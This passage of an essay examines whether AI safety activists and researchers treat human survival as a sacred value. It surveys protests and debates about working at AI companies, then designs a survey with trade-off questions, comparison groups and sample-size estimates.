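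Even a demand for a permanent ban can be based on consequences. If no experiment could ever prove a superintelligence safe, a ban that lasted until there was proof would be permanent, and an honest campaigner would say so. Protesters may also choose "permanent ban" because it is short enough for a banner, or because they expect to bargain and so demand more than they would settle for. An interviewer could test these explanations by asking Stop AI's members whether they would still want the ban if they became convinced that a particular system was safe.

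### Jobs, shares and donations

Many safety researchers work for the companies that others blockade. People have argued for years about whether they should, and Anthropic is at the centre of the dispute because its founders left OpenAI promising to put safety first. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* describes how, in 2021, prominent members of the safety community encouraged engineers to apply to the new company and billionaires allied with the community invested in it. The post criticises Anthropic for since turning towards selling its models to Amazon and the military, and 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, for continuing to recommend the company to talented engineers.

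People who favour joining AI companies argue that the companies will build advanced AI whoever works for them. If so, a careful engineer who turns down a job may leave it to a careless one. Employees can also study the most capable models and put pressure on managers. A commenter on Reichstadter's statement believed that safety-conscious employees and Amazon were the two main influences on Anthropic over SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The commenter thought this made Anthropic a good place for a hunger strike, because a protester at the door would start arguments inside the company. Supporters of engagement can make a similar case for accepting donations from AI company employees, which can pay for research that might not happen otherwise.

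Those who refuse to work at AI companies reply that capable staff speed up the race by helping a company compete, and that their presence makes the company look more responsible than it is. Employees who own shares have a financial reason to believe the risk is tolerable, and a charity that depends on their gifts may hesitate to criticise them. Sheremet left a master's degree in AI without finishing his thesis because he had decided that "the main problem is not technical". He thought the problem was companies trying to build human-level AI as fast as they could.

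Most of this disagreement concerns facts, such as how often employees change a company's decisions and whether rivals would move as fast if the company didn't exist. Two people who place the same finite value on survival could answer those questions differently and reach opposite conclusions. So could two people who hold survival sacred, since each would choose whatever she thought lowered the total risk. A refusal points to a sacred value only if the person would still refuse after becoming convinced that taking the job would make extinction less likely, because she would then be following a rule about her own part in the work.

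Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 raised the same issue as Baron and Spranca's example of shares in a logging company. Buying ten shares would have almost no effect on what Anthropic builds, so refusing to buy them on moral grounds could indicate a rule of this kind. But this would be weak evidence, because about half of the conditional opponents in Lim and Baron's study also objected to investing.

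The offering made the dispute public. TechSpot notes that Anthropic's prospectus had warned investors that AI might end humanity, and Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, mentions AI researchers among the protesters that day. The offering also made the question of donations more pressing, because founders can turn shares into gifts more easily once the public can buy them. In his January essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. A safety group that turned down such a gift might be protecting its independence, or it might regard the money as tainted however much good it could do. The amount could help show which, since a group worried about its independence might accept a small gift with no conditions, while one that considered the money tainted would refuse any sum.

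### Fanaticism, as seen from inside the community

Writers in the community have described sacred values as a danger. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, defines fanaticism as absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means, including violence. The essay counts fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It argues that fanatics' sacred values often rule out compromise, which makes war more likely and so increases existential risk. On this view, people who want humanity to survive have a practical reason to be wary of sacred values, perhaps including their own.

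The essay distinguishes fanaticism from strong moral conviction, using the example of Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but stayed open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence. A person can therefore hold survival sacred without being a fanatic in the essay's sense. The protesters described here share at least King's opposition to violence. Stop AI describes itself as nonviolent, and the hunger strikers have put only their own health at risk.

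Still, the essay is weak evidence that the community is free of sacred values, because its main examples are Nazism, communism and religious fundamentalism, and people recognise rigidity more easily in their enemies than in themselves. Reichstadter's phrase "malignant conspiracy" resembles the essay's second feature, but one angry sentence at the end of a 30-day fast is a poor basis for judging him.

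### The people in the photographs

Journalists photograph AI safety advocates who chain doors or carry placards more often than those who compare grant proposals. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, reports a gap between how urgent advocates consider the danger and how open they are to drastic measures. Someone who held survival sacred might still avoid hunger strikes because she thought they would discredit the cause, so a lack of drastic action is no better a guide than drastic action to whether advocates hold survival sacred.

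The numbers are also small. Kaufmyn spoke to about 20 people outside City Hall after her sentencing, and the October walkout drew about two dozen to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. Other events have drawn larger crowds. Hundreds joined a San Francisco march in July 2026 (Hunter, 2026, *Photos*), and around 1,000 people attended a Pause AI rally on 21 November, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pause AI's British branch began with a two-person protest in 2023 and gained tens of thousands of sign-ups within days in September 2026, according to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*.

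As protests grow, they become less representative of people who work on AI safety. One sign at the October rally read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", and Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, helped organise a London march on 5 December that also opposed the expansion of data centres. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, residents who object to a data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. A survey of protesters outside an AI company might find many who would refuse any trade-off, but some of them would be trying to protect water supplies or their profession rather than AI safety.

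## How a direct test could be built

A researcher who wanted to test AI safety people directly could take much of the study from questionnaires that psychologists have already published.

### Four published questionnaires

In *Protected Values*, Baron and Spranca use an item that asks whether any benefit could justify a given action. The psychologist Carmen Tanner and her colleagues wrote a Sacred Values Measure, in which people rate how far they agree that an issue is beyond compromise. *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies that ask people how closely a view reflects their sense of right and wrong. William Swann and his co-workers measured identity fusion first with pictures and later with a set of statements. *On the Nature of Identity Fusion* (Gómez, Buhrmester and colleagues, 2011) reports tests of those statements on Spaniards, Americans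 and immigrants to Spain.

| Questionnaire | Format | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Protected-value item | One choice out of three for each action | "This is not acceptable no matter how great the benefits." |
| Sacred Values Measure | Five statements, rated from 1 to 7 | This is something "that we should not sacrifice, no matter what the benefits" |
| Moral conviction items | Up to three questions, rated from 1 to 5 | How much are your feelings about this "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions?" |
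| Verbal fusion scale | Seven statements, rated from 0 to 6 | "I am one with my country." |

Answers to the protected-value item depend on the response options and the order of the questions. When Baron and Leshner gave people two options, 57% of the answers were absolute. When they gave another group ten options, including several kinds of exception, 38% of the answers were that no situation could make the action acceptable. In their last experiment, people accepted harm to values they called absolute in 36% of cases when they judged the cases before making general statements, and in 18% when they made the general statements first. A study of AI safety should therefore put the trades before any general statement, or randomise the order.

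The Sacred Values Measure suits this subject less well than its name suggests, because two of its five statements are about cost-benefit analysis and putting a monetary value on things. An effective altruist who approves of such analysis for everything will score low on every issue, and someone who distrusts it will score high. Asking each person about a second issue, such as malaria, would show whether the score has anything to do with AI. On an earlier version, a job offer with ten extra days of holiday also scored unexpectedly high, but this problem largely disappeared after Tanner's group revised both the scale and the job question. Scores on the measure also correlate with outrage at more than 0.76, so a high score and an angry reaction are not independent signs of a sacred value.

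Respondents can easily see what the moral conviction items measure, and a person can have a strong moral conviction while still accepting trade-offs. Skitka and colleagues warn against averaging convictions about different issues, so "preventing human extinction" and "building superintelligence" need separate questions. They also report that people with strong moral convictions tend to resist settling a dispute by procedure. High scorers should therefore be less willing than others to change their answer after a public vote.

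The fusion scale would help show whether a refusal comes from loyalty to a group or cause. Its scores are fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.71 between answers six months apart. The older picture question, in which people choose among five drawings of a small circle (the self) and a large one (the group), had a correlation of 0.56. But the scale's statements are about countries, and one of them, "I make my country strong", sounds odd if "my country" is replaced with "the effort to prevent extinction". *Feeling Understood fosters identity fusion* (Gomez, 2024) describes fusion with a group, an individual or an ideology, which gives some support for rewording the scale.

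The researcher would still have to check that the new version measured a single trait. The original may not do so either. In a sample of 411 people at a Chilean university, *Confirmatory factor analysis of the Verbal Identity Fusion Scale* found that two traits explained the answers better than one. Jiménez (2016), in *The Dynamic Identity Fusion*, presents a computer version of the circles that records their overlap on a continuous scale and would need less rewording than the verbal scale.

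### The trades

None of these questionnaires includes a trade involving extinction from AI, so the researcher would have to write those questions, perhaps using the wording below. The researcher should ask respondents to suppose that the figures come from the most objective source they can imagine, as Baron and Leshner did when asking about engineered wheat.

| Trade | Question |
|---|---|
| Money | A company wants to build a superintelligence that adds [amount] to the risk of human extinction. In return, it will give $1 billion to parks and museums in your country. Should it go ahead? |
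| Medical progress | The superintelligence adds [amount] to the risk of human extinction. It will also prevent 100 early deaths from a rare disease. Should the company go ahead? |
| Lower total risk | The superintelligence adds [amount] to the risk of extinction from AI. It removes twice as much extinction risk from engineered pandemics. Should the company go ahead? |
| Better future | The superintelligence adds [amount] to the risk of human extinction. If humanity survives, life will be 5% better for everyone who ever lives. Should the company go ahead? |
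| Public consent | Every country has held a well-informed vote on a proposal you rejected, and large majorities approved it. Should the company now go ahead? |

The money goes to parks and museums because a respondent who could choose the cause might choose AI safety. At Zhang's price of $100 million per basis point, $1 billion would remove ten basis points of existential risk. That is far more than most versions of the question add, so even someone who held survival sacred could accept the trade.

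The computer picks the amount at random from the five levels below. The last column shows how someone would answer both the money trade and the medical trade if they counted only the 8 billion people alive today and valued each life at $10 million.

| Added risk of extinction | Average number of deaths | Cost | Should the company go ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | $80,000 | Yes |
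| 1 in a billion | 8 | $80 million | Yes |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $80 billion | No |
| 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $8 trillion | No |
| 1 in 100 | 80 million | $800 trillion | No |

At $10 million each, 100 lives are worth $1 billion, so this person gives the same answer to both trades. Someone who treats life as sacred but will trade lives for lives might refuse the money at one in a billion but accept the medical progress.

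The test includes the better-future trade because it alone separates people who hold survival sacred from those who count astronomical numbers of future people (see the earlier table of predictions). At all five levels, a 5% improvement is worth more than the added risk, however many future people someone counts.

Only people who have refused a trade would see the question about public consent. Some may change their minds because they were asked twice. To measure this, half of those who refused could see the same trade again with an irrelevant detail, such as the country where the company has its offices, instead of the vote.

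### Varying the risk

Each respondent should first see only one level of risk for each trade, and later see all five levels of the money trade together. Bartels and Medin found that a question's format can reverse the apparent effect of a protected value on quantity sensitivity, so a result found in both formats would be more convincing. The researcher should also leave inconsistent answers uncorrected. Baron and Leshner's software made people correct their answers if they approved a larger risk more readily than a smaller one, which could make random answers look sensitive to quantity.

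A control question is necessary because people ignore quantities in ordinary matters too. It could use the same five levels of risk for something nobody holds sacred, such as a day-long power cut. A respondent who gives the same answer at every level for both extinction and power cuts is probably not thinking about the numbers.

*Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* (Baron, 1997) reports that judgments of value also depend on whether people or nature caused the harm. That is a reason for the trade that lowers total risk to pair AI with engineered pandemics, which people would also cause, instead of asteroids.

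These questions all concern whether someone may impose a risk, but Tanner and Medin found that protected values had more to do with duties to act. The researcher could reverse the money trade by asking whether a government should spend $1 billion to remove the same risk. The person in the table would spend it to remove a risk of one in a million or more. Someone who thought that no sum could outweigh any risk to survival would also spend it to remove a risk of one in a trillion.

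### Anger at the person who proposes the trade

Each question could come from a named person, say an economist called Dr Lee. Half of the respondents would read that she compared the risk with the benefit and recommended going ahead, and the other half would read that she made the same comparison and recommended against it. Everyone would then rate their anger at her from 1 to 7. Respondents who object to the comparison itself should be angry even when she recommends against going ahead, while those who accept comparisons should be angry only when they disagree with her recommendation.

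The study could also test whether respondents get angrier as the offer improves, which is the most telling sign of a sacred value in the research on other causes. Half of the respondents would see $10 billion in the money trade instead of $1 billion. The person in the table gives the same answers at both sums and has no reason to be angrier at the larger one.

Asking respondents how hard they found the choice would also help. *What's bad is easy* (Lichtenstein, Gregory and Irwin, 2007) found that people dislike decisions about taboo subjects but consider them easy. Someone who weighs the money against the risk should find the trade hardest at risks between one in a billion and one in a million, where the answer changes, while someone who holds survival sacred should find it easy at every level. Respondents also need a "don't know" option with space for a reason, because someone who skips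 the question may be confused by the numbers rather than offended.

### Repairing the question about proven safety

Respondents asked about a superintelligence that has proved safe may not believe the premise, so researchers should ask whether they do. After answering the main question, respondents could say whether they could imagine a safe system fully, partly or not at all, and then estimate the chance that a system described this way would still cause a catastrophe.

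A direct test could use answer options like those in Baron and Leshner's wheat experiment. In 16% of answers, people said that the wheat would be acceptable if everyone could be certain it would do no harm, but that nobody ever could be. In 25%, they feared a slippery slope, in which approving a harmless case would lead people to approve harmful ones. A survey with a single yes-or-no question could count all of these answers as absolute opposition, along with the 4% that rejected even harmless wheat.

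A rule against building a system may lead some respondents to doubt that it could be safe, so the researcher should not simply drop everyone who rejects that premise. The researcher should instead report both the number of absolute opponents who accepted the premise, which is probably too low, and the total number of absolute opponents, which is probably too high.

### Comparison groups

A high rate of refusal among AI safety people means little without a comparison, so three other groups could answer the same questions.

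Safety researchers could be compared with AI researchers who do not work on safety, since both groups have similar technical knowledge. If safety researchers refused trade-offs more often, familiarity with AI could not explain the difference. But the two groups probably differ in how dangerous they think AI is, so the survey should ask each person to estimate the risk. Researchers outside safety may also have careers that depend on building more powerful systems. They would be easy to find, since CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people worked in AI development in the United States in March 2026.

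Effective altruists in global health share the habit of comparing costs with lives, but they work on a different problem from those in AI safety. If they accepted the trades and effective altruists in AI safety refused, the refusal would probably not come from the movement's general way of thinking. Both groups should also answer a parallel set of questions about malaria deaths. People in global health might be as rigid about malaria as safety people are about extinction, in which case the rigidity would come from devoting a career to a problem and not from anything specific to AI. People who choose AI safety may also give more weight to future generations, and this comparison would not control for that difference.

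Comparing AI safety people with a sample of the general public would show whether they are unusual. The researcher should compare men with men and women with women, since a mostly male group of engineers could look more flexible than the public only because it has more men. In Lim and Baron's study, American women had more protected values than men, and in Baron and Leshner's last experiment, men accepted harm to such values in 34% of cases and women in 13%.

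### How many people the study needs

Suppose that 50% of AI safety people and 30% of a comparison group would refuse $1 billion for a one-in-a-trillion risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if the groups are really the same, the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The middle term measures how much the answers vary within each group, and the last is the square of the difference between the groups. Smaller differences need many more people, so distinguishing 50% from 40% would need about 385 in each group. Comparing AI safety people with three other groups creates three chances of a false alarm, and keeping the overall rate at 5% raises the number needed in each group from 90 to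 about 120.

Ninety people are enough to compare refusals between groups, but not to measure how refusals change with the amount of risk. With five risk levels, there would be only 18 people at each. Even if the researcher compared the two lowest levels with the two highest, with 36 people in each pair, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 31 percentage points or more.

In September 2025, AI safety organisations had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other work. This estimate leaves out many academics, and it counted 10 technical staff at one research centre where a member put the number at about 18. A sample of 90 people would be about 8% of the 1,100, which is a realistic target.

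The required sample is much harder to reach if each part of the field needs its own 90 people. Four subgroups would take 360 people, a third of the field, and if only a quarter of those invited replied, the researcher would have to invite 1,440, more than the whole field. Organisations that mainly do advocacy had only about 80 staff between them, so they would fall short of 90 even if everyone replied, though volunteers could make up the difference. The researcher could also recruit from the 2,000 to 2,500 people that AI safety research fellowships expected to graduate in 2026, but newcomers may be less attached to the cause than people who have worked on it for ten years.

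### How the study could mislead

Many respondents would know what the questions were for. Readers of LessWrong know the study about saving birds from oil ponds and Yudkowsky's advice to "shut up and multiply", and some would give the answer they had learned was rational. Showing each person only one level of risk at first would make it harder to give consistent answers on purpose. The researcher could also ask respondents at the end whether they had read about sacred values, and compare those who had with the rest. But if those who had read about them accepted more trades, the reading might have changed their values as well as their answers.

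People may also choose answers to influence how others see them. Critics compare the movement to a religion, which gives members a reason to look flexible, while a protester may want to look uncompromising. An anonymous survey whose invitation mentioned only "technology and risk" would reduce both temptations.

Nobody can carry out the trades, so the study would measure what people say they would do, and Baron and Leshner warn that their results don't predict behaviour. The researcher could add one real choice, similar to Ryan's experiment with lobby groups. If the respondent agreed, the researcher would give $1 to a group that lobbies for faster AI development and $10 to a safety organisation of the respondent's choice; otherwise, neither would get anything. Anyone who cared only about results should agree, unless they thought the $1 would do more harm than the $10 would do good. A refusal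 would suggest that the respondent has a rule against helping the other side, though loyalty could also explain it. It would not show whether the respondent held survival itself sacred.

Recruitment could change the result more than the wording of the questions. Suppose that activists make up a quarter of the field and 80% of them refuse the money trade, while only 20% of everyone else does. The true refusal rate would be 35%, but if the researcher advertised through protest groups and activists became half of the sample, it would appear to be 50%. Advertising on the Effective Altruism Forum could make the rate appear too low, because it would attract people who are comfortable putting prices on things. Inviting a random selection of staff and registered volunteers would take longer but be less likely to skew the sample, provided the researcher also reported how many people in each group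 declined to take part.

The 35% describes neither activists nor the rest, so publishing only that figure would hide the difference between them, even if the sample were perfectly representative. The researcher should report the results for each subgroup first. For groups too small to survey, such as the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the researcher would learn more from long interviews that take each person through all five levels of risk than from a percentage.
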